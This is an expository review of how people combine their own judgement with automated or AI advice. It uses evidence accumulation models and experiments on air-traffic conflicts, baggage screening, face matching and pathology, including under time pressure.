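A veto gives the person a role even when the machine is much faster. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised a ten-level scale of automation, which Sheridan later took up with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000). At the sixth level, the computer acts unless the person stops it within a limited time. Some real systems allow very little time.

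If the screener has a one-second veto window, she will seldom finish her own judgement in time, so accuracy stays close to the software's 90%. With a four-second window, she usually has time. But if she vetoes every answer she disagrees with, and a veto switches the decision to the other answer, the final answer is always hers and accuracy drops to 85%. The airport would then have waited four seconds for a less accurate answer than the software gave after 0.2 seconds.

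Her veto is likely to improve on the software's decision only when the software is more likely to be wrong than right. Her disagreement isn't enough reason to veto, because the software is right in 61% of their disagreements. She needs another sign of an error, such as a clear view of a gun barrel that the software has missed.

### The influence of a faster partner

The first answer can influence the second even when nobody has to accept it. In *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads*, 84 people watched changing patterns of red and blue dots and chose the more common colour, first alone and then in pairs. In pairs, each person saw the partner's choice as soon as the partner made it, but neither could change an answer after giving it.

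The person with the lower threshold tended to answer first. The lower that person's threshold was, the less accurate the pair was on average, while the more cautious partner's threshold had no detectable effect. People who answered second were right more often when the first answer was right. This is only weak evidence of influence, because both people saw the same dots and an easy pattern would help both. But in a drift diffusion model with an added push towards the partner's choice, the estimated push was positive for nearly everyone.

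Despite this, people were about as accurate in pairs as they had been alone. The less cautious partners raised their thresholds, and the more cautious ones gave less weight to their partners' choices. In simulations, a cautious person with a much hastier partner did best by ignoring the partner almost completely. With a more similar partner, some influence helped, though even the ideal amount added only about 1.5 percentage points.

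The people who answered first here were less cautious, not more skilled, because response times depended mainly on thresholds and hardly at all on evidence rates. In some earlier studies of larger groups, more confident or knowledgeable people answered first, and the others benefited from following them. People can't infer caution, confidence or knowledge from a machine's speed, because software that answers in 0.2 seconds does so on easy and hard images alike. It also won't raise its threshold to suit a slower partner unless someone has designed it to.

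Participants in the experiment also learned the right answer after every trial, so they could find out how far to trust their partners. A screener gets far less feedback on which to base her trust in the software.

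## How a machine's advice enters a person's decision

A screener who works with software can base her decision on the image and the machine's answer. Berger and colleagues' formula for advice treats her response as a single choice between accepting and rejecting that answer, which is enough to predict her accuracy but not how long she takes. In the drift diffusion model, advice can affect both, because it can change where the evidence starts, how fast it builds up or how much of it she requires.

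The examples below use a screener whose evidence rate and noise are both 1 and whose threshold is 1.5. Working alone, she is right 95% of the time and takes 1.36 seconds on average.

### Head start, evidence rate and threshold

If the screener counts the software's advice as evidence she already has, her balance of evidence begins above zero when the software flags a weapon. She then needs less evidence from the image to answer "weapon" and more to answer "harmless".

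Advice can also change her evidence rate by affecting how she interprets what she sees for as long as she looks. Once the software flags a bag, an ambiguous metal strip may look a little more like a gun barrel at every glance. In the table, this effect adds 0.5 to her rate when the advice is right and subtracts 0.5 when it is wrong.

Or she may change her threshold simply because a machine is there. If she relaxes and lowers it to 1 for both answers, she becomes faster and less accurate on every bag, whether the advice is good or bad.

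| Effect of advice | Accuracy, good advice | Accuracy, bad advice | Time of correct answers, good advice | Time of correct answers, bad advice | Time of errors, bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% | 1.36 s | 1.36 s | 1.36 s |
| Head start of 1.10 | 99.7% | 55% | 0.39 s | 1.96 s | 0.39 s |
| Rate raised or lowered by 0.5 | 99% | 82% | 0.98 s | 1.91 s | 1.91 s |
| Threshold lowered to 1 | 88% | 88% | 0.76 s | 0.76 s | 0.76 s |

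A head start and a changed rate both make her more accurate with good advice, less accurate with bad advice, and slow when she correctly overrules the machine. The best clue to which one is at work is the speed of her errors on bad advice. These errors are quick with a head start, because she was nearly at the threshold before she looked at the image, and slow with a changed rate, because the image and the advice favor opposite answers the whole time she is deciding.

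If the machine's advice only lowers a person's decision threshold, her accuracy doesn't depend on whether the advice is right. She is trading accuracy for speed along the same curve as before, which she could have done without the machine.

Lowering the threshold for only one answer works much like giving that answer a head start. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of these models for behaviour in traffic, points out that a lower threshold and a head start cannot be told apart in a model with a single threshold, and that a person's expectations may also affect the evidence rate.

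### The ideal head start

Suppose the software is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent of the screener's. Before she looks, its answer is then nine times as likely to be right as wrong. In the model, a balance of evidence x corresponds to odds of e^(2x) when the rate and noise are 1, so the ideal head start z satisfies

e^(2z) = 9, which gives z = ½·ln 9 ≈ 1.10

With a threshold of a and a head start of z towards the correct answer, her accuracy is

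P = (1 − e^(−2(a+z))) / (1 − e^(−4a))

For a = 1.5, this puts her accuracy at 99.7% when the advice is right. When the advice is wrong, z is −1.10 and her accuracy is 55%. Since the advice is right nine times out of ten, her overall accuracy is 95%, exactly what it was without the software. It doesn't change because she still stops only when the total evidence, including the advice, reaches odds of about 20 to 1.

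Her average time is the distance the evidence has to travel, a(2P − 1) − z, divided by a rate of 1. She takes 0.39 seconds on average with good advice and 1.26 seconds with bad advice, or 0.48 seconds overall. She is nearly three times as fast as before and equally accurate, which she could not achieve alone.

She could also use the benefit to be more accurate. With the same head start and a threshold of about 2.3, she would still take 1.36 seconds but be right 99% of the time, and 91% of the time when the advice was wrong. The drop to 55% therefore comes from using the whole benefit to decide faster.

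The more reliable the advice, the larger the ideal head start becomes. At a threshold of 1.5, her overall accuracy is 95% in every row of this table:

| Reliability of advice | Ideal head start | Average time | Accuracy when advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.55 | 1.08 s | 85% |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.48 s | 55% |
| 95% | 1.47 | 0.03 s | 5% |

Even software much less reliable than the screener saves her some time. With the most reliable software, she hardly looks at the image and follows nearly all of the software's mistakes, though it makes few.

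If she needs less certainty, she may not have to look at all. A threshold of 1 corresponds to odds of 7.4 to 1, or 88% certainty. Advice that is right 90% of the time exceeds that, so the ideal user accepts it at once. She is then right in 90% of cases instead of 88%, but she is wrong whenever the software is wrong.

Anyone who examined one of those errors would call it over-reliance, even though no other policy would have served her better at that threshold. Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues (2021), in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, make the same point about "misuse", their field's usual term for acting on wrong advice. A person who always follows an aid that is more accurate than they are will sometimes misuse it by this definition. Berger and colleagues show that taking more advice raises accuracy when the machine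 is better than the person, but can lower it when the person is better. An investigator judging whether someone relies too much on a machine needs to look at their whole record, including the times the machine was right.

The calculation assumes that she knows how reliable the advice is. Overestimating its reliability makes her less accurate, while underestimating it mainly slows her down. If she treats 75% reliable software as 95% reliable, her accuracy drops to 76%. If she treats 95% reliable software as 75% reliable, she is right 98% of the time but takes 0.94 seconds, far longer than she needs to.

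It also assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad and that reading the advice takes no time. If missing a bomb is far worse than searching a harmless bag, she shouldn't accept "harmless" on 90% reliable advice alone.

*Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) describes a strong head start as a danger in itself. It proposes that fluent AI answers push people's starting point so close to acceptance that they hardly check anything, and that designers should build in contradictions to return the starting point to neutral. That would help people who trust a machine too much. But for the ideal user of 90% reliable advice, starting from neutral would mean discarding the advice, and her average time would rise from 0.48 seconds back to 1.36 with no gain in accuracy.

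### An air-traffic experiment

Strickland and colleagues tested how people use advice in a simulated air-traffic task. Two aircraft at the same altitude flew at right angles towards a crossing point, and people had eight seconds to judge whether the aircraft would come within five nautical miles of each other. The 24 participants, mostly students, each made 2,400 judgements over two days, half of them with an aid that printed "conflict" or "non-conflict" beside each aircraft.

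The aid was wrong on one randomly chosen trial in ten, so its errors were independent of people's own, as in the calculation above. The researchers also matched the aided trials with unaided ones in which the aircraft had the same speeds and distances.

| | With the aid | Matched trials without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when advice was correct | 94% | 89% |
| Accuracy when advice was wrong | 73% | 89% |
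| Time of correct answers, correct advice | 2.08 s | 2.03 s |
| Time of correct answers, wrong advice | 2.48 s | 2.02 s |

Overall, people were right about 92% of the time with the aid, slightly more often than they were alone (89%) or the aid was by itself (90%). But in the first session they were clearly slower with the aid, taking 2.61 seconds against 2.22 without it. In the second session the gap was smaller (1.95 seconds against 1.82), too small to meet the researchers' strict standard of evidence.

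The gain of three percentage points may therefore come partly from people taking more time when they had the aid. Nobody measured how accurate the same people would have been if they had taken that long without it.

The participants also gave the advice too little weight to be as accurate as possible. By a rough calculation from signal detection theory, someone who was right 89% of the time alone and used the aid ideally would have been right about 95% of the time. That person would have scored 98% when the advice was correct and 63% when it was wrong.

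*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* starts from the observation that people with aids often fall short of the best performance statistically possible. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) cites earlier research suggesting that people require less evidence for an answer when the aid gives it, but that they lower their standard by less than would be ideal.

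People can rely too much on their own judgement even when they know how good the advice is. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (2026), Zonca, Giampino and colleagues had 89 people estimate the direction of moving dots, see an artificial adviser's estimate, and then give a final answer. Compared with a statistical ideal, people gave too much weight to their own judgement and confidence. They fell furthest short with the best advisers, even when the experimenters told them how good both they and the adviser were.

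### Holding back the opposite answer

In the air-traffic results, correct answers after good advice were, if anything, a few hundredths of a second slower. None of the three simple effects in the first table fits this. A head start or a higher evidence rate should make correct answers faster when the advice is good, and a lower threshold should make all answers faster.

The diffusion model does not easily represent this because it tracks a single balance of evidence, so evidence against one answer is automatically evidence for the other. Strickland and colleagues instead used the linear ballistic accumulator, in which each answer has its own counter and the first counter to reach its threshold determines the decision. In that model, advice can speed up the counter for the recommended answer, which they call excitation, or slow down the counter for the opposite answer, which they call inhibition.

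In the earlier example, the counter for the wrong answer finished after 0.47 seconds, just ahead of the counter for the right answer at 0.50. If correct advice slows the wrong counter from 1.5 to 1.2 units per second, that counter takes 0.58 seconds, so the person answers correctly after 0.50 seconds. If the advice instead speeds up the right counter from 2 to 2.3 units per second, the person answers correctly after 0.43 seconds.

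Wrong advice slows the counter for the right answer, so that counter loses more races and finishes later when it wins. This matches the drop in accuracy to 73% and the extra half-second people took to overrule the aid.

The researchers fitted the model and found both effects, but inhibition was much stronger. The estimated inhibition was 10 to 13 times its uncertainty, compared with two to three times for excitation. Thresholds hardly changed. They were slightly lower with the aid in the second session, but simulations suggested this had little effect on performance.

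Inhibition is a useful safeguard because slowing one counter can't carry the other to its threshold, so the person still has to look at the aircraft before answering. With enough excitation, the advice could trigger an answer by itself. The differences between participants fit this account, since those with stronger inhibition gained more accuracy from the aid, while those with stronger excitation lost more accuracy when it was wrong. But people whose accuracy rose most with correct advice also tended to lose the most accuracy with wrong advice (a correlation of 0.79).

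A reviewer suggested that people might get a head start by reading the advice before they look at the aircraft. Strickland and colleagues tried a version of the model that allowed this and found no support for it.

They suggest that researchers without enough data to fit a model could recognise inhibition by three signs in the averages: good advice raises accuracy, bad advice lowers it, and bad advice slows people down. But the head start in the first table also produces all three signs, so a better test would also require that good advice doesn't make correct answers faster. Even then, a cautious person with a head start could look similar. At the higher threshold of about 2.3, correct answers after good advice take 1.18 seconds, not much less than the 1.36 seconds the screener originally took alone.

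### What the bonus rewarded

People in this experiment had a strong reason not to act on the advice alone. In the aided blocks, they earned one point for a correct answer, lost one for wrongly rejecting the aid's advice, and lost nine for wrongly accepting it. They didn't know the exact weights, but they were told that they would lose substantially more for accepting wrong advice. The points determined a bonus of up to five Australian dollars per block.

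Someone who always followed the aid would have been right on 540 of the 600 trials in a block but scored zero, because the 60 errors would have cancelled all 540 points. Under this scheme, agreeing with the aid was worthwhile only if it was more than 83% likely to be right on that trial. With equal penalties, the threshold would have been 50%.

At the average accuracies, people using the aid as they did would have earned about 62% of the maximum bonus. Had they ignored it and performed as they did alone, they would have earned about 69%. So they relied on the aid too little to maximize their accuracy, but too much to maximize their bonus. Perhaps they misjudged the penalty or found it hard to ignore advice printed next to the aircraft they were judging.

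Such a scheme favours inhibition because it rewards people for making up their own minds and using the advice as a check. Strickland and colleagues acknowledge that people might use advice differently if accepting bad advice had milder consequences, or if the aid were clearly better than they were.

### From adviser to trigger

*Automated decision aids* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2022), a second air-traffic experiment by the same group, compared aids that were right 75% and 95% of the time. Both aids raised accuracy when they were right and caused more errors when they were wrong. As before, people took longer when they correctly overruled wrong advice than they did on matched unaided trials. The 75% aid had smaller effects on choices and response times, and people trusted it less.

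In the model, the 75% and 95% aids influenced people in different ways as well as by different amounts. People mainly took the 75% aid's answer as advice, without treating it as direct evidence. The 95% aid's answer counted directly as evidence for the recommended choice, so it prompted that choice more directly. People who treated the aid's answer as evidence most strongly also tended to report more trust in the aid.

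This is roughly what an ideal user would do. At a threshold of 1.5, advice that is right 75% of the time should move the screener about a third of the way to an answer, and advice that is right 95% of the time almost all the way. The participants' change of method suggests that using advice mainly through inhibition isn't a fixed habit, though it doesn't prove that they had worked out the right weight.

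In studies so far, people rely largely on inhibition when an aid is no better than they are, and start to use excitation when it is more reliable (summarised in Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026, *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*).

The guide also reanalyses an experiment in which people judged conflicts and, in some blocks, also had to watch for aircraft with particular call signs and press a different key for those. Inhibition from the advice was clear with this extra task, but the evidence for it was weak without the task. Excitation was close to zero in both conditions, though higher without the extra task. The researchers consider this sensible, because advice that triggered a quick conflict judgement could make people answer before they noticed the call sign.

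Thresholds were lower in the aided blocks, unlike in the 2021 experiment. An aid can therefore make people settle for less evidence as well as change the evidence itself. A manager who saw only that staff had become faster couldn't tell how much of the gain came from useful advice and how much from deciding on less evidence.

### Finding a hostile ship

People had much more to gain from an aid in another task. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), people saw their own ship on a screen with six others. One of the six was hostile and was either hunting them by closing in or shadowing them by copying their movements. To find out which, people moved their own ship and watched how the others responded. About a quarter of every ship's moves were random, so a single suspicious move was weak evidence of hostility.

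People could make between five and 35 moves, at least a second apart, before naming the ship and its behaviour. Each extra move gave them more evidence but took more time, so the number of moves is a rough measure of how much evidence they required. From the sixth move on, an aid highlighted the ship it ranked as most likely to be hostile.

The 126 people in the analysis did eight trials alone, 16 with the aid and two more alone. With the aid, they were right 75% of the time, about 25 percentage points more often than without it. They also used fewer moves, 15.9 on average compared with 20.0. A shift along their original speed-accuracy tradeoff can't explain these results, because it would have made them slower as they became more accurate.

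Practice may explain some of the time saved. In the last two trials, again without the aid, people used only about 17 moves, just over one more than they had used with it. But practice can't explain the gain in accuracy, because people were less accurate in the last two trials than at the start. In those last two trials, accuracy was 50% for people who had received explanations of the aid's choices and 39% for the others, a difference that may be due to chance.

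Each explanation was a line of text, such as a count of how often the highlighted ship had recently shadowed the person's own. The explanations raised trust slightly but made no detectable difference to accuracy, the number of moves, or how often people followed the aid.

People still did worse than the aid, which picked the right ship 87% of the time. The comparison is slightly unfair to them, because they also had to identify the behaviour, and they got that wrong in 7% of the cases where they had found the right ship. If they had always followed the aid and misidentified the behaviour at the same rate, they would have been right about 81% of the time.

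When the aid was wrong, people chose its ship 71% of the time. They agreed with it 87% of the time overall, so they must have chosen its ship about 89% of the time when it was right. They could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not well. If they had followed the aid more often, they would probably have been more accurate but also accepted more of its mistakes.

### Why some aids save time

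The aid in the ship study was far better than the people it advised, who found the answer only about half the time on their own. In the 2021 air-traffic experiment, people were about as accurate as their aid. The ideal user relies more on advice when her own evidence builds up slowly, because the same advice saves her more time looking. If the screener's evidence rate were 0.5 instead of 1, with the same noise, she would need an average of 4.4 seconds instead of 1.1 to gather as much evidence as 90% reliable advice gives her at once.

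The two aids also gave different kinds of help. In the air-traffic task, people could see both aircraft, and the advice only added a second opinion. In the ship task, the highlight showed people which of six ships to watch. Even if they then made up their own minds, they no longer had to remember the movements of all six, so they could gather useful evidence faster. Strickland and colleagues expected something like this, and noted that an aid that reliably directs attention would probably save time in search tasks. A frame around a suspicious shape in a cluttered bag might do the same for a screener if it marks the right shape.

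Patton and colleagues didn't fit an evidence accumulation model, so their results can't show whether the highlight gave people a head start, a better evidence rate or both. Unlike the air-traffic experiment, theirs didn't penalise people more heavily for accepting wrong advice. The studies differ in all these ways at once, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

There is some evidence for head starts in medical tasks. The review *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild* (Boag, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which people received a cue to the diagnosis before they classified images of cells. The cue was right 65% of the time, and people shifted their bias towards the answer it indicated.

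*Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) also reported a head start. In each of two experiments, 46 people saw X-rays with advice about whether a bone was broken and pressed a key to agree or disagree. The advice was right about 60% to 65% of the time and was labeled as coming from either an AI or other people, who were described as radiologists in the second experiment.

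Participants took longer over advice labelled as AI than over human advice, by 90 milliseconds in the first experiment and 47 in the second. In the model, slightly higher thresholds accounted for this delay, and evidence rates did not differ. A preference for agreeing with the advice had an effect 5 to 30 times as large as the difference between AI and human advice.

However, that preference is hard to interpret as a head start. A person sets a head start before examining the X-ray, so it can't depend on whether the advice is right. But the researchers let the model's thresholds differ between right and wrong advice, and in the second experiment people appeared to need less evidence to agree than to disagree when the advice was wrong, and more when it was right. At least part of this pattern must have arisen while they were looking at the X-ray. The experiments also had no trials without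 advice, so they can compare the effects of the two labels but can't show whether advice made people faster or more accurate than they would have been alone.

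## Whether time pressure makes people rely on the machine

In the 2021 air-traffic experiment, people had eight seconds for each judgement and usually took two or three, so they had enough time. Screeners with a long queue are often short of time. One argument is that time pressure makes people follow the machine more, and that the machine is then the more accurate of the two because hurrying makes only the person less accurate. Pressure should therefore make the pair more accurate.

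This implies that a person with a good aid will decide better with little time than with plenty. It is a stronger claim than saying that an aid is useful to people in a hurry.

### The evidence for hurrying

*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) summarises a result that Rice and Keller reported in 2009. People who had enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they tended to comply and did as well as the aid or better.

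In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) varied both time pressure and the aid's reliability. People searching for targets in a simulated drone task depended on the aid more under time pressure. This improved their performance with a highly reliable aid and harmed it with an unreliable one. The researchers thought time pressure might overcome people's reluctance to use reliable aids.

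An invented example shows how much more often a person has to give way to the machine for this to work. A screener is right 85% of the time when she isn't rushed and 70% when she is. The machine's errors are independent of hers, and when they disagree, she gives way equally often whether the machine is right or wrong.

| Screener | Accuracy with a 95% reliable machine | Accuracy with a 60% reliable machine |
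|---|---|---|
| Unhurried, gives way in 40% of disagreements | 89% | 75% |
| Hurried, gives way in 40% | 80% | 66% |
| Hurried, gives way in 90% | 92.5% | 61% |

When she is hurried, she has to defer to the better machine in more than 76% of disagreements to make up for her extra mistakes. A modest increase from 40% would leave the pair less accurate than when she wasn't hurried. With the worse machine, hurrying lowers the pair's accuracy however often she defers, and deferring more often lowers it further.

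Tunstall and Rice also varied how hard the targets were to find. Time pressure helped less when the targets were easy to find, presumably because people who can spot a target quickly gain little from a machine's advice.

### Relying more without trusting more

*Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) suggests that demanding conditions leave people with fewer mental resources for deciding whether to rely on the machine, so they decide by intuition. This may explain why a hurried person would follow a machine more.

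The drift diffusion model can explain why people rely more on the machine under time pressure, even if they think about it no differently. For the screener with an evidence rate of 1, the ideal head start toward advice that is right 75% of the time is 0.55. With a threshold of 1.5, she accepts wrong advice 15% of the time. If a queue makes her lower the threshold to 1, she accepts it 40% of the time, because the same head start now takes her more than halfway to the advised answer.

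But her overall accuracy falls from 95% to 88%, exactly as it would if she hurried without the machine. Time pressure can make the pair more accurate only if the person was using the advice less well than they could have, as Rice and Keller's unhurried participants apparently were.

*Under Pressure*, a master's thesis (Van Rossum, 2025), tested this kind of model on 74 people who judged patterns resembling QR codes. They received advice, from either an AI or a human expert, that was right 60% or 80% of the time. The advice mainly gave people a head start towards the recommended answer, and their bias towards agreeing was stronger under time pressure.

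The results for AI advice supported the argument less. With enough time, people were biased against advice from the 60% reliable AI. Time pressure reduced this bias but didn't make people rely more on the 80% reliable AI, whose advice was more useful. Reducing the bias may have helped, since even the 60% reliable AI was right more often than wrong, but such weak advice can't add much. With human advisers, by contrast, pressure increased agreement only when the advice was good.

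By contrast, one experiment found that people were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to consider its suggestion (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023, *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*). In spatial reasoning and quantity estimation tasks, the experiment separately limited how long people could study a problem before giving an initial answer and how long they could then consider the AI's suggestion. The effect of the initial study time depended on the task.

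A possible reason is that being persuaded takes time. Someone who has no answer yet can decide fastest by taking the machine's, while someone who has already answered can save time by keeping their own.

### Searching bags and medical images

*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) analysed how 45 novices searched X-ray images of bags for guns and knives. Participants saw the whole image for a fifth of a second and then had to uncover it piece by piece with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of it each participant had inspected. One group had ten seconds per bag and the other had five.

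For half the bags, participants saw a red or green signal showing whether an aid had found a weapon. The aid was right 85% of the time, with eight false alarms and one missed weapon in each block of 60 images.

People in the ten-second group were right 90.4% of the time and those in the five-second group 83.7%. Across both groups, people were right 88.3% of the time without the aid and 86.3% with it. The aid made people slightly less accurate, which isn't so surprising given that they were more accurate than the aid.

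Hurrying raised misses by about nine percentage points and false alarms by four. But the experiment counted a late answer as "no weapon", so some of these misses may have come from people who were still searching when time ran out.

Rieger and colleagues found no sign that people relied more on the aid, or used it differently, under the five-second limit. People did use the aid to save effort, since they uncovered less of a harmless bag when they had it. The researchers point out that earlier studies had used much stronger time pressure, and that their task was fairly easy and their aid only moderately reliable.

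The hurried group had more reason to rely on the aid. On a measure of ability to tell the two kinds of bag apart, the unhurried group scored 2.81, the aid 2.59 and the hurried group 1.96. The aid outperformed only the hurried group, yet that group didn't follow it more closely than the unhurried group did. In accuracy, however, the aid was only about one point ahead of the hurried group.

The experiment was small for detecting such an effect. The researchers also excluded three people, all from the hurried group, who in the second half either gave no answers or answered without uncovering any of the image. Those who answered without looking may have given up, or they may have been relying completely on the aid, in which case the analysis left out the clearest examples of reliance.

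Rieger and Manzey's *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* tested a more reliable aid and found a more favourable result. In two experiments, people looked for target letters in a simulated medical image. Time pressure made them worse at detecting the letters when they worked without the aid, but did no measurable harm when they had it. They also searched less when they were hurried and when they had the aid, which Rieger and Manzey interpret as a sign that they followed its advice without checking it thoroughly.

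Hurrying therefore neither hurt nor improved the performance of people who had the aid. At both levels of time pressure, they did worse than the aid alone.

### Matching faces against the clock

A border officer checking a passport has to decide whether the traveller is the person in the photo. This is surprisingly hard with strangers. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 members of the public 78 pairs of photos. In half of the pairs, both photos showed the same person. The photos disappeared after two, five or ten seconds.

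Participants gave a first answer and rated their confidence in it as "guess", "probably" or "definitely". They then saw the answer from a simulated facial recognition system and gave a final answer, without seeing the photos again. The experimenters told them truthfully that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

Overall, accuracy rose from 65.3% for first answers to 78.9% for final ones. The table shows accuracy by viewing time. Its figures for first answers are calculated from the published averages.

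| Viewing time | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Gain in percentage points | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 62.8% | 77.6% | 14.8 | 17.7% |
| 5 s | 65.5% | 79.3% | 13.8 | 17.0% |
| 10 s | 67.6% | 79.8% | 12.2 | 14.8% |

The gain was significantly larger at two seconds than at ten. People who saw the faces for two seconds and then received the machine's input were about ten points more accurate than they were alone after ten seconds, so the machine did more than shift their usual tradeoff between speed and accuracy. How much time it saved is less clear, because the study limited only viewing time and people could take as long as they liked to answer.

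The machine also reduced the accuracy lost by looking for two seconds instead of ten, from 4.8 points to 2.2. The experiment supports giving an aid to people who are short of time, but not hurrying people who already have one.

An earlier version of the experiment, with an easier set of faces, showed a similar pattern but no statistically significant effects, despite a large sample. Hua and colleagues suspect that people did so well alone that the machine could add little. This is plausible and fits Tunstall and Rice's finding about easy targets. If so, the benefit under pressure may be hard to detect in tasks that people do well.

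### Why people changed more answers

People changed their answers more often after a two-second look than after a ten-second one. The study's title describes this as greater reliance on automation, but people who make more mistakes disagree more often with an accurate machine, so they have more chances to change their answers.

A baggage screener who is right 85% of the time will disagree with software that is right 90% of the time on 22% of bags, if their errors are independent. If hurrying reduces her accuracy to 70%, they will disagree on 34%. If she adopts the software's answer in half of their disagreements whether or not she is hurrying, the share of bags on which she changes her answer rises from 11% to 17%, even though she trusts the software no more than before.

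By a rough calculation, people's first answers in the face experiment conflicted with the machine's on about 36% of pairs at two seconds and 32% at ten. They changed their answers in about 49% of those conflicts at two seconds and 46% at ten. More than half of the increase in changed answers at two seconds therefore came from more conflicts, and only the rest could reflect a greater willingness to follow the machine. Hua and colleagues make the same general point in their discussion.

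To find out whether time pressure changes trust, a researcher has to count how often people give way when they disagree with the machine. Even that count isn't quite enough, because hurried people get a worse view of the evidence and have good reason to be less sure of their first answers, so they may sensibly give way more often without trusting the machine more.

### Confidence and the machine's mistakes

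People switched to the machine's answer more often when they were less sure of their first answer. The percentages below are out of all pairs at each confidence level, including pairs where they already agreed with the machine.

| First answer | Accuracy of first answers | Switched when the machine was right | Switched when the machine was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Guess" | 57% | 30% | 33% |
| "Probably" | 63% | 16% | 15% |
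| "Definitely" | 74% | 7% | 7% |

Participants' confidence only weakly predicted their accuracy. Their "definitely" answers were right less than three times for every error, while the machine was right 12 times for every error. Participants knew the machine's record but not their own. Had they known both, they would have deferred to the machine in nearly every disagreement, even when they felt sure.

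After getting the machine's advice, people chose "definitely" for 44% of their answers, up from 34%. These "definitely" answers were right 87% of the time, so the extra confidence was largely justified.

People had trouble recognising the machine's mistakes, however. By a rough calculation, when they disagreed with the machine, they deferred to it about half the time if it was right and about 40% of the time if it was wrong. They couldn't look at the faces again, so they had little to judge by except their memory and first impression.

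After people saw the machine's answer, they became less accurate on the pairs it had got wrong. Their accuracy fell by 44% of its original value when they had two seconds to view a pair, 45% at five seconds and 31% at ten. The difference between viewing times was not statistically significant, so the larger drops at two and five seconds are not strong evidence that time pressure increases over-reliance.

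That is weak reassurance, because the machine made only two errors in the 26 pairs at each viewing time (92.3% accuracy), so each person had very few chances to resist a mistake. Testing this properly would take a much longer experiment.

Specialists seem to respond to pressure in a similar way. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists, estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They did this first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Each time, half the images had a ten-second countdown.

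Under the countdown, participants' average error rose from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points without the AI, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 with it. Their reliance on the AI increased from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate). *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which reports on the same experiment, found that their confidence hardly changed, falling from 3.65 to 3.63 out of five.

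Here too, the increase may overstate any change in trust. The scale compares how far the final estimate is from the first with how far it is from the AI's, regardless of the direction of the change. If a pathologist first says 20%, the AI says 40% and the pathologist then says 15%, the score is 0.17, even though the estimate moved away from the AI's. Rushed estimates probably vary more from one occasion to the next, which alone could raise the score.

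The pathologists replaced a correct judgement with the AI's wrong one in 7% of cases, both with and without the countdown. A judgement counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25% tumour cells, a cut-off for a genetic test. In those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. But each average covers just 19 judgements that varied widely, so the difference could easily be chance.

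### Why the pair does worse than the machine

In the face experiment, people with the machine's help scored 12 to 15 points lower than the machine alone, so they would have done better by copying its answer every time.

When people saw pairs of faces for two seconds, they were wrong and the machine was right on roughly 33 of every 100 pairs, and they were right and the machine was wrong on about three. They kept their own answer on about half of the 33 and about two of the three. Compared with always following the machine, they lost some 16 correct answers and gained about two, which accounts for nearly all of the gap.

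Time pressure makes this balance worse. At ten seconds, people were wrong and the machine right on only about 28 pairs in 100. The less people can see, the more good advice they can reject and the fewer of the machine's errors they can catch. Hurried people therefore have to defer to the machine much more often just to keep their combined accuracy from falling.

In this research, a person working with a machine often does worse than the machine alone. Rieger and Manzey (2020) take that observation as the starting point for another baggage experiment, and Hua and colleagues describe a face-matching study in which people made mistakes even though the system they were using made none. The exception is Rice and Keller's hurried participants, who matched or beat their aid.

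Very strong time pressure may explain the exception. If people have too little time to form their own opinion, they can only pass on the machine's answer. The pair is then as accurate as the machine, but the person contributes almost nothing. If an airport wanted screeners to catch the software's mistakes, rushing them this much would defeat that purpose.

### Unreliable advice, money and explanations

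Relying more on an AI can't help if its advice is right only half the time. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task people get right about 55% of the time. The researchers chose reviews so that their AI was wrong on half of them, and didn't tell the workers how accurate it was.

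Each worker gave an answer, saw the AI's decision and could then change the answer. In the ordinary condition, a correct decision earned 50 cents. To create pressure to perform well, the researchers added an 80-cent penalty for each error in one condition. Another condition paid the 50 cents only if workers decided correctly within 30 seconds.

The two kinds of pressure had opposite effects on pace. With money at risk, people took 40% longer on their first answers and 10% longer to consider the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. With the time limit, they averaged 20 seconds per review instead of 30 and became slightly less accurate. They had about ten seconds left, so they hurried more than the limit required.

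Some workers also saw an explanation of the verdict, either highlighted words in the review or a short text written by ChatGPT. In the ordinary condition, the ChatGPT text made workers better at both accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. The penalty and the time limit each cancelled those benefits.

The time limit seems more likely to have made people worse at telling good advice from bad than to have made them rely more on the AI. This may be because they had less time to compare the explanation with the review. Haduong and Smith attribute the harm to heavier reliance, and one worker did report going along with the AI on the timed reviews. But heavier reliance should have led people to accept correct advice more often, and they accepted it less often.

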